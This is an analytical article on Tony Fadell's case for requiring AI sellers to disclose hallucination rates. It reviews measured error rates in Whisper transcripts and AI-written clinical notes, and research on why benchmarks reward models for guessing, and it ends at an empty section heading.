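# Tony Fadell's case for disclosing how often language models hallucinate

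## What Fadell has said about hallucination

Tony Fadell is an American engineer and investor who led the creation of the iPod at Apple and later co-created the iPhone. After Apple he founded Nest Labs, which made a home thermostat that adjusts itself to its owners' habits. Google bought Nest in 2014 for $3.2 billion. Fadell did not remember either employer very fondly, according to *Here's What iPod and Nest Creator Tony Fadell Says About Apple* (Reisinger, 2017). He now runs Build Collective, an investment firm whose portfolio Insight Partners' *From software to hardware* (2026) puts at around 150 companies. He has also become chair of Smartex, whose AI cameras check fabric for defects, according to a November 2026 report, *Tony Fadell chairs AI fabric startup Smartex* (Stan, 2026).

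Since October 2024, Fadell has publicly criticized large language models. He says that they make things up too often, that businesses are adopting them without knowing how often this happens, and that governments should require more openness about it. He has made this argument in brief spoken remarks on several occasions, so anyone weighing it has to piece it together.

A large language model, or LLM, is a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It can answer questions and write, producing text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. The problem, as Fortune (2023) explained to general readers, is that a sentence can fit the pattern of ordinary writing without being true.

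A hallucination is output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Output can be true and still be unsupported. For example, software that turns a recorded consultation into notes for a doctor might list a drug that nobody mentioned. Even if the patient does take that drug, the line is a hallucination because nothing in the recording supports it, and a doctor who relies on the notes can't tell which entries came from the recording and which are guesses that happen to be right.

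Hallucination was already publicly known when Fadell took it up. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in 2023 that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Fadell's complaint was about how often the errors happen and who gets to know, which Altman's quip didn't address.

### TechCrunch Disrupt, October 2024

Fadell made the case most fully on 29 October 2024, in an onstage interview at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco. In the most widely repeated remark from the interview, he told the audience that he had been doing AI for 15 years and added, "I'm not just spouting shit. I'm not Sam Altman, okay?" The audience gasped, according to Slashdot's *'I'm Not Just Spouting Shit'* (2024), a short summary of TechCrunch's report. Sherwood News' *iPod creator Tony Fadell* ran the remark under a headline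 in which Fadell says outright that Altman is spouting. Fadell clearly implied this but did not quite say it; he was vouching for himself and using Altman as a contrast.

The relevance of the 15 years is debatable. The AI product Fadell is known for shipping is the 2011 Nest thermostat, which does one job and is very different from an LLM. A Slashdot reader made roughly this point, listing the many things "AI" has meant since the 1960s. But the thermostat helps explain Fadell's perspective, because he had sold people a narrow system that had to work in their homes every day.

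His description of LLMs was that they are "know-it-alls". As Benzinga's *iPod Co-Creator Tony Fadell Dismisses ChatGPT Type LLMs* (2024) relays it, he thought them useful for things like entertainment and too prone to error for everyone to adopt them everywhere. He set them against specialised models, which he said "don't hallucinate", a strong claim and one that suits an investor in specialised models. LLMs aim to be general, he said, because "we're trying to make science fiction happen". (Benzinga states at the foot of its article that AI tools helped to produce it and that editors reviewed it, which is a little awkward given the subject.)

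According to Slashdot, Fadell then cited a University of Michigan study that found hallucinations in 90% of the patient reports ChatGPT had generated. "Those could kill people," he said. The origin of the 90% figure is complicated.

Fadell added two complaints to his warning, that "we don't know what problems it causes" and that "we don't even know how it works". Slashdot readers responded to the second. One replied that nobody knows how Fadell's brain works either, and that people would be stuck if they could trust only what they fully understood. Others answered that people have long experience of human judgment, including the ways it goes wrong, but nobody has a comparable record for these systems.

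That answer is more convincing than the line it was meant to defend. People trust plenty of things they can't explain because those things have a track record. A published error rate would be part of such a record. A hospital could use it to learn something about what to expect from a product, though not how the model works. So of Fadell's two complaints, only the one about unknown problems leads naturally to disclosure.

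Fadell spent less time on the remedy than on the problem. Slashdot reports that he urged government regulation of AI transparency. Sherwood News interpreted him as saying that the industry is headed for rough days unless businesses built on LLMs are open about data and hallucinations. Neither reports him saying what a rule would contain.

Recall's *Nest founder Tony Fadell on next generation of promising deep tech startups* (2024) gives a fuller account, but it is a machine-generated summary of the recording, so it is at best a guide to the order of topics. It places the call for rules in a passage about businesses "hiring" AI agents, just after an idea for a LinkedIn-style public profile of each agent and before the medical example. If that order is right, Fadell was thinking mainly of business customers deciding what to buy, and he mentioned patients to show the harm a bad purchase could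 do.

### How the argument developed after 2024

A year later, in October 2025, Fadell spoke at ScaleUp:AI, a conference run by the investment firm Insight Partners. He again compared AI to a know-it-all, this time describing a type of person he would never hire, someone who sounds right until you look behind the scenes. He also made the point about missing numbers more plainly than he had in San Francisco. He granted that AI does very well in plenty of cases, but said "we don't have all the stats of where it doesn't work".

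Insight Partners, paraphrasing him, adds that nobody documents how these systems fail or has error tracking in place. This gap matters much more for a financial assistant, a legal tool or a medical scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes) than for a consumer app whose worst outcome is a bad photo filter.

At Disrupt, Fadell had emphasized the risk of patients dying, but at ScaleUp:AI he emphasized the risk to a company's reputation. He said anyone about to risk a brand, or to replace a worker, "better know what's going to work". The change probably reflects the audience, but it also matters to the case for disclosure. A company that fears for its brand has a reason to demand error figures from its supplier even if no law requires them, whereas a patient has no such bargaining power and usually doesn't know which software drafted the notes.

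Because founders lacked figures on how often models hallucinate, Fadell advised them to start with internal operations, keep AI away from customers until it had proved reliable, and have people review its work before letting it replace anyone. He called AI-driven customer support "absolutely horrible" for customers. He also said that AI "hallucinates less if it has the best context", meaning that it makes fewer errors when it has the relevant facts about the user and the situation.

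Fadell singled out two uses for their returns: medical scribing and insurance coding, which turns treatments into the codes insurers use to determine payment. Scribing is a striking choice because he had used AI-written patient reports as his example of what could kill people. The two positions are compatible if the model is narrow and a doctor checks the draft, but they then rely heavily on that doctor. Fadell also has a financial interest in scribing, since Build Collective has invested in Nabla, which makes a medical scribe.

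Fadell also talked about government at ScaleUp:AI, where he was more pessimistic. He was discussing small open-source models that fit on a phone and that any hostile group could get, and he said that "there's not going to be a regulatory way of stopping it". Deliberate misuse is a separate problem from honest sellers not publishing error rates, but the remark shows that he does not think regulation can solve every problem with AI.

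In January 2026, the journalist Eric Newcomer asked Fadell whether Apple could build a dependable consumer product on AI that gets things right 90% of the time. Fadell went further on the cause of hallucination, replying in Newcomer Podcast's *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device* (2026) that LLMs have "fundamental problems" that lie in the way developers create them. The conversation then turned to abstention, when a model says it doesn't know instead of answering. The complaint was that ChatGPT never abstains and can't tell whether its answers are right. The transcript is machine-made and doesn't mark who is speaking, so the exact wording may be unreliable. If the fault is built in, customers can't expect the next version to remove it, which strengthens the case for telling them how often models hallucinate.

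On the same podcast, Fadell spoke more warmly about the LLM company Anthropic than his 2024 remarks would suggest. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "doing a great job" of turning it into a real business. He said coding was an incredible application for an LLM because it is so closely tied to language. He had been trying Anthropic's Claude and was getting back into coding after years away, though he found the product hard for non-programmers to approach.

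This is a change of emphasis. In 2024 Fadell blamed hallucination on generality, and Claude is a general-purpose model, meant to answer questions on any subject. In 2026 he praised a well-chosen application built on top of it. Errors are also easier to catch in programming, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a doctor can't test a sentence in a patient's notes that way.

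Fadell was as critical of Altman as before, but his criticism was now about money, not hallucination. He told Newcomer that OpenAI's strategy was "spray and pray", and that Altman was playing a dangerous game of becoming too big to fail by drawing in so many investors and governments that none could afford a collapse.

Fadell's later statements address errors only indirectly. In June 2026, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Father of the iPod and iPhone on building taste, judgment, and creativity* (2026), he said, "You still need humans in the loop," and urged people not to surrender their thinking to the machine. Lenny's Newsletter lists that surrender as the biggest risk facing people who build products. The advice is sensible, but it shifts the work of catching errors to users, who would do it better if they knew where errors tend to occur.

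After that, when Fadell talked about trust, he mostly meant trust with personal data. 9to5Mac's *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell* quotes from his July 2026 column for CNET, in which he argues that whoever controls a person's connected devices can build the most trusted assistant, and worries that such an assistant might be addictive. At an MIT festival that autumn, he said that trust and security come first for anything people hand over to an AI system, and that only Apple could currently provide them, according to *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026), in which the Chinese trade site RFID世界网 relays TechCrunch's report. In Lisbon in November, he repeated that more context means better answers, in an interview about OpenAI's hardware plans that Edwards (2026) published in Fortune as *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*. None of these later accounts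 has him renewing his October 2024 demand for government rules on transparency.

### The argument in steps

Fadell's remarks together form a five-step argument, though he never laid it out this way and one of the steps is not his.

1. LLMs make things up often. Fadell stated this at Disrupt, with the 90% figure as his evidence, and in 2026 he added that the fault comes from the way developers build the models.
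2. The people who buy and use these systems cannot see how often. He stated this too, loosely in 2024 and more exactly in 2025, when he spoke of the missing "stats".
3. In serious uses the errors do serious harm. He stated this about patients in 2024 and about companies' reputations in 2025.
4. Sellers will not disclose enough unless someone makes them. This step is supplied. Fadell has attacked OpenAI's finances and Altman's credibility, but in none of these accounts does he argue that sellers hold error figures back or would go on doing so.
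5. So governments should require disclosure. He stated the conclusion, as a call for regulation of transparency. What sellers would have to publish, and how they would have to measure it, he left open.

The argument depends on the supplied step more than it seems to. Someone could accept the first three steps and still think the market will lead sellers to disclose, because hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't give figures. The courts might also push sellers to disclose. One Slashdot reader argued that regulation already exists, because anyone harmed by an AI system can sue both the company that used it and the company that made it. Another joked about remembering to file the suit after dying. Lawsuits do come only after the injury, but that doesn't show that sellers would withhold the figures without a disclosure law.

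The second step also needs care, because sellers already admit that their products err. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Lefkowitz (2026) collects the small grey notices under the main chatbots. Gemini's and Claude's ask users to double-check responses, and ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Lefkowitz wonders how a user is supposed to know which information is important. Such a notice would read the same whether the product was wrong once in ten answers or once in ten thousand. For Fadell's argument, disclosure has to mean publishing specific, measured information about a system's errors, which a general warning does not contain.

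Fadell's remark that "we" lack the figures is also ambiguous. He may have meant that developers have them and customers don't, or that nobody has them, which is how Insight Partners took it. If developers have the figures, a law would require them to publish what they already know. If nobody does, the law would have to make developers measure hallucination rates first, which costs more and requires somebody to decide what counts as an error.

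Fadell's other remedy, choosing specialised models over general ones, doesn't remove the need for disclosure. A hospital told that a medical scribe hardly ever invents anything needs to see the figures, just as it would if told the same about ChatGPT. This also applies to the companies in Build Collective's portfolio.

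## The 90% figure and how error rates are measured

Fadell's 90% figure probably comes from an Associated Press investigation published on 26 October 2024, three days before he spoke in San Francisco. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, looked into Whisper, an OpenAI program that transcribes recorded speech. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings told them that, before he started trying to improve the model, he had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. They don't say how many transcripts he inspected.

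Apart from the university, this matches the claim attributed to Fadell in almost nothing:

| | Fadell, according to Slashdot | The researcher, according to Burke and Schellmann |
|---|---|---|
| Share with hallucinations | 90% | 80% |
| Documents | Patient reports | Transcripts of public meetings |
| Software | ChatGPT, which writes text | Whisper, which transcribes speech |
| Kind of evidence | A University of Michigan study | One researcher's account of transcripts he had inspected |

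The link is an inference, since Slashdot gives no title or author for the study Fadell cited, but it is a strong one. The university, the week and the company behind the software all match, and the AP article is largely about the danger to patients. A Slashdot reader made the same connection two days after the talk, though they credited the story to Reuters. Slashdot was condensing another outlet's report of a spoken remark, so some of the mistakes may not be Fadell's.

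The mistake was easy to make, because the AP article turns to the Michigan researcher right after warning that medical centers are rushing to adopt Whisper-based tools, such as Nabla's, and it mentions that some versions of ChatGPT include Whisper. Other outlets also mixed the Michigan finding with medical use. Tom's Hardware reported the finding under the headline *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*. Andrea Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, mentions the University of Michigan and "imagined medical treatments" in the same sentence. Sherwood News supported Fadell's warning by citing "a recent study on its use in medical settings".

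If this is the source, the 90% figure is not evidence of how often ChatGPT makes things up in patient reports. Fadell's broader claim that these systems often make things up could still be right, and much better measurements are available to test it.

### What researchers found in Whisper

The AP article gave several figures besides the 80%. One engineer found hallucinations in about half of more than 100 hours of Whisper transcriptions, and another developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. But an academic study cited in the same article found only 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 short clips.

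*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is peer-reviewed, and its method is public. It split nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others served as a comparison group.

The researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They had noticed that text Whisper made up tended to change from one run to the next, while correct transcription stayed the same, so they looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked those by hand. In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly correctly, then added a recipe, which involved softened butter in April and egg wash in May.

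Whisper invented text for 187 clips (1.4%) in at least one run. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses anything Whisper invented identically in both runs. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. These contained invented violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases thanking the audience for watching, as in a YouTube video. The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and hallucinations were more common in clips with long pauses.

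These results are now mostly of historical interest. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips still triggered hallucinations. None of the 187 did in tools from five other companies, but that comparison is biased toward those tools because the researchers chose clips on which Whisper had failed. The study and the AP article also aren't independent, since Schellmann co-wrote both.

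Newer research has found far higher rates by testing Whisper on recordings without speech, where any text is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for large-v3 on their own test set, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The 40.3% and 86.88% figures don't measure how often Whisper hallucinates in medical consultations, though consultations do include silences.

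### Why a small error rate can affect most documents

Much of the spread in these figures comes from differences in the unit measured. A hallucination rate can be the share of sentences, ten-second clips or whole documents that contain a hallucination.

Suppose a document makes 40 statements, and each independently has a 4% chance of being a hallucination. The chance that none is a hallucination is 0.96^40, or about 20%, so about 80% of such documents contain at least one hallucination. If the chance per statement is 1.5%, that share drops to about 45%. In general, with *n* statements and an independent chance *p* of hallucination in each, the share of documents with at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

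| Chance of error per statement | 10 statements | 40 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 45% | 78% |
| 4% | 34% | 80% | 98% |

Someone can truthfully quote the error rate per document to alarm people or the rate per statement to sell the product. For 40-statement reports, an error rate of only 5.6% per statement would produce Fadell's 90% rate per document.

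The same arithmetic largely reconciles the AP's figures of 80% from the Michigan researcher and 1.4% from the academic study. If every ten-second clip has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, then 19 minutes of speech has about an 80% chance of containing some, and public meetings often last longer than that. The calculation is crude because a meeting hall doesn't sound like an interview and the Michigan researcher may have used Whisper differently.

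The table's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when one bad recording ruins a dozen lines of the same transcript. The more they cluster, the fewer documents a given number of errors will affect, so the table's figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts.

### Error rates in AI-written clinical notes

Fadell was worried about notes on real patients, which are closest to what AI scribes produce. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the largest sentence-by-sentence check of such notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 setups on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

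Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors had occurred independently, about 35% of the notes would have had at least one. The true share was probably lower, because the errors were concentrated in the worst setups. One setup, which had the model break the conversation into a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. A more direct prompt had produced nine. Both used the same model, so a hospital could learn little about a product built on GPT-4 from a hallucination rate for the model alone.

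Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but left less out, which suggests that notes written without an AI scribe can't be assumed to be accurate. However, all the authors worked for Tortus AI and were testing prompts from its own product, so they had a stake in the result.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes and measured the share of notes that contained errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. In 177 notes, or 31.3%, there was at least one possible error that the panel failed to refute. Among the more startling errors, one note recorded a definite aspirin allergy after a chest-pain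 consultation in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

The 31.3% isn't purely a hallucination rate, because about 23% of the confirmed errors were omissions. The test was also a little unfair to the products, which had no patient record and sometimes invented a name or date that a hospital's own system would have filled in. Without those two kinds of error, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. On the other hand, Fox and colleagues were testing other people's products, and two clinicians who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 32 out of 33.

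The study's findings on how errors are counted may matter more than its headline figure. Telling the reviewing models to accept possible errors more readily, with no other change, raised the share of candidates that passed review from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the re-reviewed notes contained at least one confirmed error. By the harshest standard, Fadell's 90% figure for patient reports would look about right, even if only by coincidence.

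Error rates in other audits also depend on how they are measured. According to Fox and colleagues, one company that sells a scribe found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and, by the same measure, in 20% of physicians' own notes. Another company reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided. In a 2024 test that Andrea Fox describes, 21 of 50 medical summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o contained incorrect information. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so comparing it with a rate per summary makes no sense.

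Many researchers don't measure hallucination. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two had counted hallucinations or errors. At least for that area of medicine, this supports reading Fadell's complaint to mean that nobody has the figures.

Severity matters as well as frequency. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that test, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A seller who published only a hallucination rate would leave out about three-quarters of the major errors.

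Hallucinations also vary widely in severity. Fox and colleagues found 44 cases in which a scribe had turned something like "yesterday" into a specific calendar date, and the reviewing models rated only two of them important. The invented aspirin allergy is more serious because it could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A count that treats the two kinds of error alike gives little indication of whether anyone is likely to die, which was Fadell's point in raising patient reports.

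### General-purpose models

A reviewer can check every line of a clinical note against the transcript. A chatbot that takes questions on any subject has no such fixed source, and its hallucination rate depends heavily on what people ask it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a finding that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions were about well-settled science. The Alzheimer's review cites evidence that LLMs responded in detail to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases. The first figure is a share of references and the second is a share of deliberately misleading prompts, so neither can be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter hallucinations.

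Web search also changes the figure, sometimes for the worse. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. That answer would have passed a test of whether it matched its source but failed a test of whether it was true.

Error rates also depend on how abstentions are counted. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, its error rate is 20%. If another answers 60, gets 5 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 40, it is wrong on 5% of the questions, or about 8% of the answers it gives. The second model also gives fewer right answers, 55 against 80. All of these numbers are fair, but a buyer needs to know which one the label uses.

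In August 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 was "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models. This claim is of limited use by itself because it doesn't give an error rate. To use it, a hospital or bank would have to find out the unit in which errors were counted, which questions were asked, and whether the model could search. It would have to look in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and limits.

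The number of tries matters too. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it will get all of five tries right only about 86% of the time. A business that plans to put the same question to a model thousands of times, in slightly different words, needs to know how often the model is right on every try, which a score from single tries doesn't measure.

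Whether LLMs still hallucinate "often" depends on the task. Invented references were rare when ChatGPT answered questions about well-settled science, but Fadell's word still seems fair for longer documents such as clinical notes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and uses scribes like the ones Fox and colleagues tested would have about six notes a day with a confirmed error, and would have to find those errors before signing. That rate is well below 90%, but it is high enough to support the first step of Fadell's argument.

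## Why models hallucinate and whether specialised ones avoid it

Fadell blames hallucination on the attempt to build one model that can answer everything. He told the Newcomer Podcast that a huge general-purpose model answers without identifying whether a person is talking about medicine, law or something else. To narrow the task, he says, developers should train a model on material from one field, add guard rails that limit what it will answer, and give it more context.

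Some hallucinations fit this explanation well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested a mathematical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek something called "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Nothing in the question points to a field, and a model confined to one field would at least have had fewer wrong answers to choose from. General-purpose models also have users who want opposite things. A doctor would not see hallucinations as a benefit, but in 2023 the president of Jasper AI, which helps marketing firms write pitches, told Fortune that they were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas.

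Other hallucinations don't come from confusion about the field. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and attributes hallucination to facts that models can't learn and to the tests that developers use to judge models.

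### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares learning at this stage to labeling photos of pets. With enough photos labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the two apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will always make mistakes, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, so models rarely misspell words, but they can get obscure dates wrong because those are as arbitrary as the pets' birthdays.

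Kalai and his co-authors turned this into a theorem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random errors. Use the model to sort the pile by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The theorem links the share of statements the model sorts wrongly to the share of errors in the text it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

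Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. For birthdays the last two terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

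For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many things in the sample turned up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. Country capitals appear over and over in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

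The theory doesn't explain the well-known problem of invented references. Scholars advertise their publications in many places, so references should rarely appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database.

This partly supports Fadell's claim that the fault lies in how developers create LLMs. But the theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained, and developers then train them further, partly to remove such errors. The second half of the explanation covers why this further training doesn't remove them all.

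### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a one in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they end up favoring models that guess.

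The authors' solution is to take points away for wrong answers and tell the model so in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering scores better than abstaining only above that threshold. The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

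| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.9 might suit a question about a drug dose, while a pub quiz could use zero.

OpenAI used two of its own models to illustrate the problem. It had tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure.

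| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 22% | 24% |
| Answered wrongly | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A model that always abstained would score zero, beating both. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained more often than o4-mini, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

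By these figures, the complaint on Newcomer's podcast that ChatGPT never abstains is almost true of o4-mini but not of every OpenAI model. Months before the podcast, OpenAI had reported that one of its GPT-5 models abstained on about half of a hard test. Whether a model abstains depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a buyer can't tell from an accuracy score whether it will.

In their 2026 Nature paper, Kalai and his co-authors tried a simple way to reduce errors on the same questions. The model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Judging from the published scores, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A company that used the method would therefore make its product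 more reliable but lower its place in accuracy rankings.

The experiment bears on the podcast's other complaint, that ChatGPT can't tell whether its answers are right. The models could often detect when two answers disagreed, which is a useful warning. But when the questions stated a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models tested got so many wrong that they would have scored higher by always abstaining. The models had some ability to recognise likely errors, but they were badly overconfident.

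### Replies and newer work on abstention

Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and the company has an obvious reason to like an explanation that puts much of the blame on the whole field's tests. The paper's arithmetic holds regardless, but it is harder to say how much of the hallucination in real products comes from those tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, points out that Kalai and his co-authors name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two experimentally.

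In 2023, before the theory appeared, the linguist Emily Bender raised a more basic objection, telling Fortune that language models "only ever make things up" and are right only by chance. Chance does not easily explain how reliably they name capitals, or why disagreement between two answers helps to predict errors. But Bender also expected that better models would still fail on obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice. That fits the theory about rare facts very well, and it is a problem for anyone relying on users to catch mistakes.

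In an essay that ScienceAlert carried, the academic Wei Xing responds to OpenAI's research by arguing that better tests wouldn't be enough, because users want confident answers to any question and a model that checks its uncertainty needs much more computation than one that guesses. The two-answer method, for example, has to generate and compare two answers for every question. But GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate suggests that companies will accept some of these drawbacks.

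If rewards are the problem, changing them in training should help, and some evidence suggests it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models credit during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

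Stating the penalty in the question works less well, at least for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 questions. On a subset of these, with the threshold at 75%, adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the penalty. Without the line, some models abstained at a low threshold and then answered the same question at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. The four larger models in the Nature paper abstained more as the penalty rose, so this may be partly a weakness of small models.

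Moon's result suggests that a seller could raise its abstention rate enormously by adding a sentence to the instructions, and the product might then decline questions it would have answered correctly. A published abstention rate is therefore of little use to buyers unless they also know how often the remaining answers are right.

### Do specialised models hallucinate less?

In 2024 Fadell said that specialised models "don't hallucinate". Whisper is a clear counterexample, since it does one job and still invents text. Fadell could reply that Whisper isn't narrow enough, because it transcribes speech on any subject. He couldn't say that of medical scribes, and the commercial ones that Fox and colleagues tested also invented things, such as physical examinations during telephone calls.

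The weaker claim that specialised models hallucinate less could still be true. Error rates for scribes alone can't settle it, because they don't show how a general chatbot would have done with the same consultations. The theory of rare facts gives some reason for doubt. A model trained only on medical text might learn drug names and the usual course of a disease better, because these come up often. But the dose a particular patient takes may appear nowhere in its training data, so the model would have to get it from the consultation or the patient's record.

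This makes Fadell's advice about context more promising than his advice about training. A scribe has all the context it needs, since everything it is supposed to write down is in the conversation. When Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 complete transcripts, it hallucinated in 1.47% of the sentences in its notes. That is far below the error rates on SimpleQA, whose questions come with no source document, although a sentence in a note and an obscure quiz question are too different for a fair comparison. Context probably helps a great deal, but it doesn't eliminate hallucinations.

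Chatbots usually get added context by searching the web or a collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucination. They warn that models are still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing useful, and that some errors occur even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials.

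Guard rails may be the strongest part of Fadell's remedy. Kalai and his co-authors note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by connecting a database of answers to a calculator and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is safe because it declines questions outside its range. A medical model with good guard rails similarly refuses legal questions. But a rule about which subjects it may discuss can't stop it from inventing a symptom when it writes up a consultation.

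Fadell also said in January 2026 that ChatGPT couldn't draw a clock face or understand what a clock says, because it doesn't think graphically. He expected developers to combine LLMs with "world models", which represent physical rules, and to send each question to the right model. His remark is almost a year old, and failures like this can disappear with the next model. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted correctly. It is a general-purpose model, so specialisation didn't account for its success. The clock example would need retesting before it could be used against a current chatbot.

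### Fadell's stake in Nabla

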